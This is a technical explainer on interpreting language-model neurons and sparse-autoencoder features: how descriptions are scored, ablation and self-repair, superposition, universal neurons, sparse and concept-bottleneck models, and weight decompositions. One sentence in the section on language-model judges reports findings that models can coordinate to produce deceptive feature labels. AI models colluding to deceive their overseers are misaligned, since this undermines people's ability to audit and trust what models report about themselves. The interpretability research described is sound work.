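A correlation does not show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every text that activates the feature but also many that don't, so it has high recall and low precision. The description "stop after don't" misses the texts with "won't", so it has high precision and low recall. EleutherAI points out that simulation scores favour recall, and therefore broad descriptions.

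Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for 300 of GPT-4's best neuron descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted the description and checked how many activated the neuron. For recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked how much of it fitted the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

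The names failed on about a third of the sentences that should have activated their neurons, even though these were the top 0.6% of neurons by GPT-4's own scoring. Recall was a strict measure, because any activation above zero counted. The descriptions were still useful, since the F1 score was zero when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can score so well. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error affects the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is

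$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, the description could receive a perfect score even though its precision is only 0.5.

Newer tests can share this weakness. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a language model reads a feature's description and 14 texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. Ten of the texts are random, and random text rarely contains the near misses that would reveal an overly broad name.

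Suppose the river neuron activates on 90 of 100 sentences about rivers. Its name, treated as a prediction of when it activates, then has a precision of 0.9. If only 45 of 100 activating passages from a mixed corpus are about rivers and the rest are about money, recall is 0.45 and the F1 score is 0.6. A test that used only the neuron's strongest Wikipedia passages would have missed the activations on money.

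### Generated examples

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested vocabulary projections with generated sentences, which can also test any other name and cover cases that are rare in a corpus. A sentence's activation is the maximum over its tokens, since a neuron may respond to a single word. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge, checking only whether sentences that match the concept have a higher average activation than neutral ones may oversimplify, because a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

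Avrahamy and colleagues used 40 sentences per set and required the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level, but their random baseline still passed between 17% and 25% of the time. A likely reason is that the two sets differ in subject whatever the name, and a neuron may happen to respond more to one subject than the other. The 5% threshold is therefore a poor guide to how often a wrong name will pass.

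Shuffling names gives a more direct baseline. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which describes a method for giving one neuron several names, includes a control that assigns each name to a feature it was not written for. If a test is informative, scores should fall sharply under this control. A second control gives the naming model a set of unrelated texts, which should not produce a coherent name.

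A feature named after a meaning should also activate however that meaning is expressed. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) counts how often features labelled with a topic fail to activate when the same content appears in different words, another language or another script. Failures would suggest that the feature depends on the form of the text as well as its topic.

The river neuron would easily pass the basic test, because forty sentences about rivers would activate it far more than forty about football and cooking. The neutral sentences would expose its response to money only if some of them happened to be about finance. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that tests of this kind favour names that are slightly too narrow, while tests in which a judge has to recognise activating texts favour slightly broad ones. Using both kinds improves the chance of catching either error.

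### Finding the odd one out

Intruder detection does not require a name. A judge reads five texts and tries to pick out the one that doesn't belong with the other four, which activate the neuron strongly or to a similar degree. Guessing gives 20% accuracy, so if judges do much better, the four texts must have something recognisable in common.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 SAE features. Accuracy rose to 78% for texts from the highest range of activations. It was lower for weaker activations but still well above chance, so even weakly activating texts can carry information about a feature.

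The way the trials are constructed can affect the results. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applied the method to a model of protein structure, found that the number of marked positions could give away the intruder, regardless of the concept. A language model identified the intruder in 48% of trials where this number stood out, compared with 32% of the others. The cue raised overall accuracy by only about three percentage points. In 5.8% of trials, the supposed intruder also activated the feature. This happened in 22 of 24 trials for one feature, so it looked uninterpretable when it might not have been.

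Success at intruder detection shows that the other texts have something in common, but this may be their style or format rather than their subject. Random directions might also pass, since Bolukbasi and colleagues often found patterns in the top sentences for such directions. Judges would find nearly every intruder among the river neuron's strongest Wikipedia passages, but they would have much more trouble with weaker activations from a mixed corpus, such as picking out an intruder about cooking from two passages about the Rhine and two about bank transfers.

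### Language models as judges

Most of these tests now rely on a language model to write names, judge them or both. There is some evidence that this works. *SAEBench* cites a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues in which language models' judgements correlated with human ones. In the intruder experiment with 56 features, people mostly found the features more interpretable than the language model did, so the model's judgements seem to have been too strict, if anything.

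Agreement with people on average does not rule out systematic errors. *DECODE* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing failed descriptions, points out that features have no official correct description to check a model's answer against. A single score also doesn't distinguish between different failures: the feature may have no clear concept, the description may be poor, or the judge may have misread a good one. *DECODE* compares several independently written descriptions and their scores, and treats agreement as a sign of reliability. In its case study of 16,384 SAE features, three experts helped diagnose the failures. But language models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers. *DECODE* also cites findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels.

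Measuring activations is a valuable check because the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. If a model writes sentences about rivers, for example, we can measure whether a neuron named for rivers fails to activate on them. The model can still misunderstand the name when it writes the sentences. Huang and colleagues inspected their sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid, with most errors involving spelling.

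### What activates a neuron and what it causes

A neuron reads and writes through different vectors, so a name that accurately describes what activates the neuron can still be wrong about its effect. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the next word begin with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences, and the same texts would activate it in either case.

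Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both inputs and outputs. In their output test, the judge chose which of three sets of 12 texts matched the description. The model had written one set with the described feature strengthened by different amounts, and the other two with random features strengthened. The results below are for 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Source of the description | Passes the input test | Passes the output test |
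|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the neuron | 86% | 37% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71% | 46% |
| Tokens whose logits change when the neuron is strengthened | 74% | 44% |
| All three combined | 86% | 42% |
| Chance | about 50% | 33% |

Descriptions based on activating texts predict very well what activates a neuron, but they predict its effect on the output barely better than guessing. Even the best output descriptions succeed less than half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes the effect of one neuron hard to see in a short text. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to the weak effects of individual neurons, and not only to bad descriptions.

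Combining the sources worked better for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2. Descriptions based on all three passed the input test 67% of the time and the output test 65% of the time, whereas no single source exceeded 57% on either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed their tests, with one description in each pair based on activating texts and the other on vocabulary projection. The two were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the projection gave a more general concept. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

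Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Some SAE features appear "dead" because no text in the researchers' corpus activates them, but they may respond to something the corpus lacks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues searched for such inputs using words from the features' vocabulary projections and from the tokens those features promote. They found inputs that activated 62% of the apparently dead features in Gemma 2's residual stream, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers.

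Strengthening the river neuron's activation makes the model write about flows of water, traffic and money. A judge given only the name "rivers" might therefore choose the wrong set of texts. The name "flow" would do better on both this test and the recall test.

### Swapping activations

Strengthening a neuron shows what it can do, perhaps at activations that never occur in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues used a more natural test, called an interchange intervention. Suppose a neuron's name is "years", and the model correctly completes both "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". They run the first prompt but replace the neuron's activation with its value from the second. If this neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In symbols, with $b$ as the first prompt, $s$ as the second and $m_i(s)$ as the neuron's activation on the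 second, the test is whether

$$\mathrm{output}\big(b \mid m_i \leftarrow m_i(s)\big) = \mathrm{output}(s)$$

They applied the test to groups of neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions concerned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though those with descriptions about numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the words most closely accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect.

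The model's neurons therefore carried usable information about these concepts, but GPT-4's names were a poor way to find the right neurons. Huang and colleagues conclude that choosing which weights to edit by these names would work about as well as picking neurons at random. They found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer. Their results concern GPT-2 XL and names from 2023, and better names might work better. The model may also use a neuron for its named concept in a task they did not try.

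### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a neuron for a given input. If removing the river neuron makes "flows" much less likely after "the Danube", the neuron contributes to that prediction. If the probability doesn't change, the neuron may be irrelevant, or the rest of the model may have compensated for its removal.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this compensation, or self-repair, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete played. One by one, they replaced the output of each attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, and measured two effects on the logit of the model's original answer. The direct effect is the change if every other layer's output stays fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers:

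$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation}$$

If removing a layer directly lowers the logit by 1.0 and later layers raise it by 0.7, the total effect is a fall of only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found about this much compensation, 70%, in the middle layers, and it had two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was removed. Late MLP layers also tend to lower the logit of the leading answer, and they did so less when an attention layer was no longer promoting it. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such backups.

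These experiments show that a small total effect is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. They removed whole attention layers, so they do not show that a model would compensate as much for the loss of one MLP neuron.

Later layers may also counteract earlier ones when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, a layer's contribution tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. In some cases, removing the contribution made the next layer push in the missing direction. A layer cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others.

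This complicates the use of vocabulary projection, because the next layer may erase part of what a value vector writes. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the projection may be more reliable there than in many newer models. They suggest, but did not directly test, that this erasure could also explain some vague SAE labels. A layer might write several candidate concepts, and the next layer might use the context to remove the wrong ones, so some features would be briefly active on text unrelated to their names.

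Suppose the river neuron directly adds 0.40 to the logit of "flows" after "the Danube", but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.12. A researcher who measured only this total effect might dismiss the neuron. Comparing both effects with those of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer would better indicate its importance. The choice of test words also matters. If ablation also lowers the logit of "flow" after "cash" but leaves the logits of "bridge" and "valley" unchanged in passages about rivers, then "things that flow" is a better name for the neuron than "rivers".

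## Why training produces some concept vectors and many mixed ones

Training changes every weight in small steps, each in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. For a neuron in the last layer, the formula for these steps shows how a value vector can come to represent a subject without any labels.

### How similar contexts shape a value vector

Suppose the actual next token is $w$. Differentiating $-\log p(w)$ with respect to the value vector, again leaving out normalisation, gives the step

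$$\Delta v_i = \eta\, m_i \Big(e_w - \sum_u p(u)\, e_u\Big)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If the neuron is inactive, its value vector stays where it is. If the neuron is active, the vector moves towards the embedding of the token that came next and away from the embeddings of the tokens the model expected.

Take a neuron that is active after phrases like "a cup of". Half of these phrases continue with "coffee" and half with "tea", but the partly trained model gives each word only a 10% chance. The average step is then proportional to

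$$0.4\,e_{\text{coffee}} + 0.4\,e_{\text{tea}} - 0.8\,\bar{e}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\bar{e}_{\text{other}}$ is the average embedding of the other tokens, weighted by the model's predictions. The vector moves towards both words at once, and the average step shrinks to zero as the predictions approach the true frequencies.

Training also changes the output embeddings. The embedding of the actual next token moves towards the final residual-stream vector $x$ by $\eta\,(1-p(w))\,x$, and the embedding of every other token $u$ moves away from it by $\eta\,p(u)\,x$. Words that follow similar text therefore receive similar updates and end up with similar embeddings. A value vector that promotes "coffee" and "tea" will then tend to promote "cocoa" too, even if "cocoa" rarely followed the phrases that activated the neuron.

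Training also moves the neuron's input weights towards the residual stream in contexts where the value vector would have raised the score of the correct next token, and away from it where the vector would have raised the scores of wrong ones. A neuron whose value vector slightly raises the scores of words for drinks at the start can therefore become more active before those words, and training then strengthens the vector's effect on them. In earlier layers, the updates also depend on how later layers use the vector, so it may become useful to those layers without raising the scores of a recognisable group of words.

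But these formulas don't limit a neuron to one subject. If the same neuron is also active before the names of months, its value vector will accumulate their embeddings too.

The nonlinearity somewhat favours keeping drinks and months on separate neurons. Suppose one neuron responds only to evidence for drinks and another only to evidence for months. Each can have its own threshold, below which weak evidence has no effect. If both neurons respond to a mixture of the two, no threshold on either can remove weak evidence for drinks without also affecting months. Elhage and colleagues describe this as an incentive for features to line up with neurons, but stress that it doesn't guarantee they will.

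### More features than dimensions

A shortage of dimensions works against that incentive. To study the effect in isolation, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of $n$ features into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then to recover the list. Each feature $a_i$ is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network and its loss are

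$$h = Wa, \qquad \hat{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_a \sum_i I_i\,(a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2$$

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is a learned bias, and $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$.

A network with five features and only two dimensions stores more of the features as they become sparser. When every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important features at right angles and does not store the other three. When each feature is inactive 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

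Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions. Its loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. The ReLU makes some of that overlap harmless. If feature $i$ alone is active at full strength, its interference with feature $j$ adds $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$ to the loss. This is zero when the two directions point away from each other, and a slightly negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap.

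In the arrangement in pairs, drinks and months can point in opposite directions along one axis, and rivers and music along the other, with all biases at zero. If drinks has a value of 0.8 and the others are zero, the network recovers all four values exactly, because the ReLU turns the −0.8 for months into zero. If months is also active, at 0.5, the two partly cancel, and the network recovers 0.3 for drinks and zero for months.

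Whether sharing axes is worthwhile depends on how often both features in a pair are active together. Let each feature be active with probability $q = 1-S$, independently of the others and with equal importance. Sharing the axes gives an average loss of $2q^2/3$. Storing two features perfectly and using the best constant guess for the other two gives an average loss of $2(q/3 - q^2/4)$.

| How often each feature is active | Loss with two features stored | Loss with four features sharing |
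|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.007 |

Sharing is better when each feature is active less than about 57% of the time. Most subjects come up far less often than that in ordinary text.

The pentagon is riskier. Its features are numbered 1 to 5 here, in order around the circle. With vectors of length one and no bias, feature 1 on its own gives a reading of 1 for itself and 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias can remove the neighbours' readings. But if features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength, each gives a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature 2 gives 0.62, so the network would output the wrong feature. Two or more features are active together in about 8% of inputs when each is active 10% of the time, but in only 0.1% when each is active 1% of the time.

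In the toy networks, a feature can get its own dimension, share one, or go unrepresented, and the transitions between these outcomes appear to be sharp. As sparsity increases, the less important features start sharing dimensions before the most important ones do. If language models behave similarly, a few especially useful concepts would have clean directions and many less useful ones would share directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that even when all features are equally important, the best solution may omit some of them, depending on the data and the number of dimensions.

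The compressed layer in this toy model has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates are not privileged and the pentagon could be rotated freely. Its features are also independent, whereas coffee and tea often appear in the same text. Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in their toy networks, but thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

### When uneven rankings appear

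Kurtosis makes it possible to follow the development of value vectors during training. For the scores $z$ that a vector gives to all the tokens in the vocabulary, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large influence. For example, if 50,000 scores follow a normal distribution, moving 20 of them to ten standard deviations above the mean increases the kurtosis from 0 to about 3.5.

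Avrahamy and colleagues found that the median in OLMo 2 started near zero, as expected of random weights, and rose early in training. It then levelled off for the rest of the 4 trillion training tokens, and ended up highest in roughly layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers.

Some of the rise could come from changes in the output embeddings, since a few unusually long embeddings would produce extreme scores for almost any vector. But all layers share the same output embeddings, so these alone cannot explain why some layers have much higher kurtosis than others. The early rise also fits the formula for $\Delta v_i$, which gives the largest steps while the model's predictions are still poor. This is only a consistency check, because the measurements do not separate the effect of similar contexts from other causes, and nobody named the subjects of the vectors at each checkpoint.

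### The same neurons in separately trained models

If the data and the objective favour particular concept neurons, similar neurons should appear when training starts from different random weights. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and, for each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

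Some correlation would occur even if individual neurons were not special. They therefore repeated the search among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the best correlation they found there:

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\text{other models}} \big(\text{best match among neurons} - \text{best match among random mixtures}\big)$$

They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) exceeded it. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The copies shared their architecture and training data, which made matches easier to find.

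The universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific. Other neurons' values before the nonlinearity were close to normally distributed. After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families.

- Unigram neurons, the most common family, respond to one word or word fragment and occur mainly in the first two layers. Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. They found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.
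- Previous-token neurons respond to a property of the token before the current one, such as whether it contains a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text the model has read, whatever the words are.
- Syntax neurons respond to features such as negation, plurals and verb forms.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, including places in Canada, places in Japan, and medical writing.

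Only the last family resembles the drinks vector. Much of what training reliably reproduces is therefore nameable but not very conceptual.

The value vectors of universal neurons also had recurring roles. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while suppression neurons lower the probability of such a set. Others divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest. Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the network until the very end, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The pattern was similar in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. This agrees with the earlier finding that strong neurons in GPT-2's last two layers often lower the score of the leading candidate.

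Suppression neurons were more active when the next token did belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that several prediction and suppression neurons together estimate, for example, how likely the next token is to be a year, and that their errors partly cancel. This might also explain why they found so many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Another possible explanation they give is that duplicates respond to the same common features but different rare ones, which would make some apparently clean neurons polysemantic.

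Separately trained models may have more in common than the 1% to 5% of neurons that are universal suggests. Counting universal neurons would miss a concept that one model stores in a single neuron and another spreads over ten.

### The same concepts in different directions

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compares whole sets of concept directions in the residual stream. It does not test whether concepts line up with neurons, because the "axis" in its title is the direction that the output matrix reads for the model's prediction, not the axis of a neuron.

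Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of 125 million parameters that differed only in their seeds, and five were usable. He projected each layer's output onto the vocabulary and measured its angle to the model's final logits. Through most of the network, the MLP outputs were at about 85° to the final logits. Over the last four layers, the angle fell to about 55°. Oskin concludes that the middle layers work in directions that the output matrix ignores. The angle alone does not establish this, because a layer that strongly promoted medical words would also be at nearly 90° to the final logits if the next word were "the".

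He then aligned two of the models by their output directions, which matched fairly well, and compared their concept directions. These were 89.7° apart on average, about the same as for random orientations (91.4°). Repeated measurements within one model differed by only about 20°. The random seed apparently determined each model's concept directions.

This is compatible with universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared when neurons were active, which does not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. Two neurons can respond to the same text even if their models represent that text in different directions. But a concept vector copied from one model into another would probably be meaningless without some way of translating between the two models' coordinates.

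Oskin also chose a set of axes at random before training and added a loss term that encouraged the first six of the twelve layers to organise their activations along them. Seven of the eight models trained successfully and adopted these axes with little drop in quality. The prediction task therefore does not fully determine how a model organises its concepts.

### Sparse weights are easier to explain

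If mixing results from many concepts sharing the same weights, limiting the number of connections should reduce it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether the remaining weights have describable functions. It examines single numbers in MLP matrices, which are much smaller units than value vectors.

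Researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and found the positions where its predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the words around those positions and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a function $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true. With $C_0$ as the loss of the intact model, $C_\varnothing$ as the loss without the weight and $C_f$ as the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true,

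$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{C_f - C_0}{C_\varnothing - C_0}$$

They also calculated the recovery from restoring the weight only where $f$ is false. A good description should score high on the first measure and low on the second, so they required at least 0.75 on the first and at most 0.25 on the second. They also rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions. Removing one weight in the code model raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring it only at "import" and "from" reversed essentially all of this increase, and restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it.

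A function might fit only the text that prompted it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each weight's best function on new text. Their stricter test used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score passed reliably.

| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
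| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled. A version of the study for the conference ICML, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Those figures correspond to the easier test. The abstract of the later version gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column.

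The sparse and dense models trained on simple stories provide the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. On the stricter test, the share of nonzero weights that passed was about six times as high in the sparse model. Part of the difference may be due to measurement, since individual weights in dense models tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. The choice of language model also changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but didn't change the order of the four models.

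Even in a sparse model, a neuron can have several functions that its name doesn't distinguish. One neuron in the code model responded to numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responded to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights increased its activity on those verbs, while others reduced it on verbs of thought such as "believed".

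The descriptions cover when a weight matters, not what it computes. They are built from tests on nearby tokens, so they would miss, for example, a weight that matters whenever a passage is about a person. The true share of interpretable weights could therefore be higher than the table suggests. All four models are small, and the results do not show whether much larger sparse models would be as easy to describe.

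### Concepts imposed during training

Developers can also name the concepts first and train the model to use them. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in masked tokens a block at a time. The company compiled a list of over 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained a separate model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

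A concept module sits between the last transformer block and the output matrix. It splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i c_i C_i + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Each $C_i$ is a learned vector for a named concept, and $c_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly that concept is present. The formula resembles the sum of value vectors in an MLP layer, except that here the concepts are named before the vectors are learned. The term $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over a much larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder.

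The names hold because the training loss penalises the model when the $c_i$ disagree with the labels. The labels apply to passages, not to single tokens, so the model calculates the probability that concept $i$ appears at least once in a passage,

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - c_{i,t})$$

and compares it with the label. Other terms in the loss train the unlabelled part to capture what the named concepts miss and discourage it from duplicating them.

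Because the output matrix is linear, each named concept's contribution to the logit of every token can be calculated exactly. However, the three parts would add up to $h$ even if the named concepts contributed almost nothing, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. Guide Labs therefore randomly dropped $\varepsilon$ during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

The prediction objective can also cause a concept's activation to carry useful information unrelated to its label, which makes the label less accurate. To limit this, the company often replaced the model's concept activations with the correct labels, especially early in training.

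Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The named vectors exist only in the concept module, which holds 4% of the parameters. The MLP neurons in the blocks before it have no assigned names and may mix concepts as neurons in other models do.

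## Separating the concepts mixed in one neuron or group of neurons

A value vector that promotes words for both drinks and months is a single list of numbers. To separate the two concepts, researchers have to write the vector as a sum of parts, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Any method therefore needs an assumption about how a concept differs from an arbitrary direction.

### Splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions

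Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, splits a whole matrix at once. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are a layer's value vectors, and let $m$ list the activations of the layer's neurons, so that the layer's output is $Vm$. SVD rewrites this as

$$V = \sum_r s_r\, o_r q_r^\top, \qquad Vm = \sum_r s_r\,(q_r \cdot m)\, o_r$$

Each $q_r$ is a pattern of activation across the neurons, and $o_r$ is the direction that the layer writes in response to that pattern. The singular value $s_r$ measures how strongly the matrix amplifies the pattern. The layer's output is unchanged, but it is now written as a sum over patterns of neurons instead of single neurons. The $o_r$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $q_r$. Researchers can project $o_r$ onto the vocabulary as they would a value vector, or delete it from the weights by subtracting $s_r\, o_r q_r^\top$.

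*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) reports that earlier work found that the singular directions of weight matrices often promote recognisable groups of tokens. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) treats each term of the singular value decomposition (SVD) as a detector paired with an effect, and reports that this method identifies the main pathways in GPT-2 models orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network. *Beyond Components* (2025) used singular directions to find separate computations within a single attention head or MLP layer.

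But concepts need not be at right angles. Suppose a layer writes a "coffee" direction $c$ for one pattern of neurons and a "tea" direction $t$ for another. The two patterns are perpendicular and equally strong, and $c$ and $t$ have length one. Because the words are related, $c$ and $t$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they cannot both be singular vectors. SVD gives these two directions instead:

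$$\frac{c+t}{\|c+t\|} \ \text{ with } s=\sqrt{1.6}\approx 1.26, \qquad \frac{c-t}{\|c-t\|} \ \text{ with } s=\sqrt{0.4}\approx 0.63$$

They mean roughly "coffee or tea" and "coffee rather than tea". A person could name both, but neither is what the layer writes for coffee, and deleting either would affect both "coffee" and "tea".

If $c$ and $t$ were perpendicular, the two singular values would be equal, and any rotation of the pair of directions would be equally valid. A tiny change in the weights could then turn directions that each represent one concept into directions that mix the two. SVD also yields at most 768 directions for a layer of the smallest GPT-2, fewer than the layer's 3,072 neurons and possibly far fewer than its concepts.

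Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of a layer's output on ordinary text lies along such directions in Gemma 2 2B. In the MLP layer of block 18, singular vectors of the whole matrix accounted for an average of 1.6% each of the output's squared length, after subtracting what a random direction would capture. Directions computed separately from blocks of neurons averaged 17.2% each. These averages are not a fair comparison, because the block directions overlap and count the same part of the output many times. The singular vectors are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%, and with the default 36 directions their average cannot exceed 2.8%. Manvi and Tajreen do not claim that either kind of direction corresponds to a concept people can name.

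### Rotating a neuron's weights

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, which splits one weight vector at a time and allows the parts to overlap. The method assumes that a concept is a direction that gives a few tokens much higher or lower scores than the rest, so its token scores have high kurtosis. In both OLMo 7B and Llama 2, value vectors with clear subjects had unusually high kurtosis.

The procedure, for a weight vector $w$, is as follows.

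1. Choose a random vector $h$ and reflect $w$ along it, which gives a vector of the same length: $v = w - 2\,\frac{w\cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h$.
2. Project $v$ onto the vocabulary to obtain a list of scores, $z$.
3. Adjust $h$ by gradient descent, for up to 3,000 steps, to reduce the loss below.
4. Save $v$, and mask the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
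5. Return to the original $w$ with a new random $h$, and repeat until there are 50 saved vectors.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \frac{w\cdot v}{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$$

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises vectors that point away from $w$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, one of the values they tried, raising the kurtosis from 1 to 20 lowers the loss by about 0.7, which would offset a drop in cosine similarity from 1 to 0.3. Despite the method's name, the operation in step 1 is a reflection. This doesn't restrict the method, because a single reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. Using two reflections gave practically the same results.

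Masking makes the search find different directions. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran the search 20 times without it, most runs ended near the same direction. They also tried subtracting each direction from $w$ before looking for the next, but those directions reconstructed the original vector less well. With masking, the results were fairly stable. Four runs on 50 neurons, from different random starting points, gave directions that matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

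The saved vectors are called vocabulary channels. One neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B has gate channels for instructions and acceptance, and its value vector has channels for "follow", "orders" and "obedience", which could all belong to one broad subject. A neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B is more mixed. Its input weights have channels for riding and for animals such as donkeys and horses, while its value vector has channels for riding, parents and machinery.

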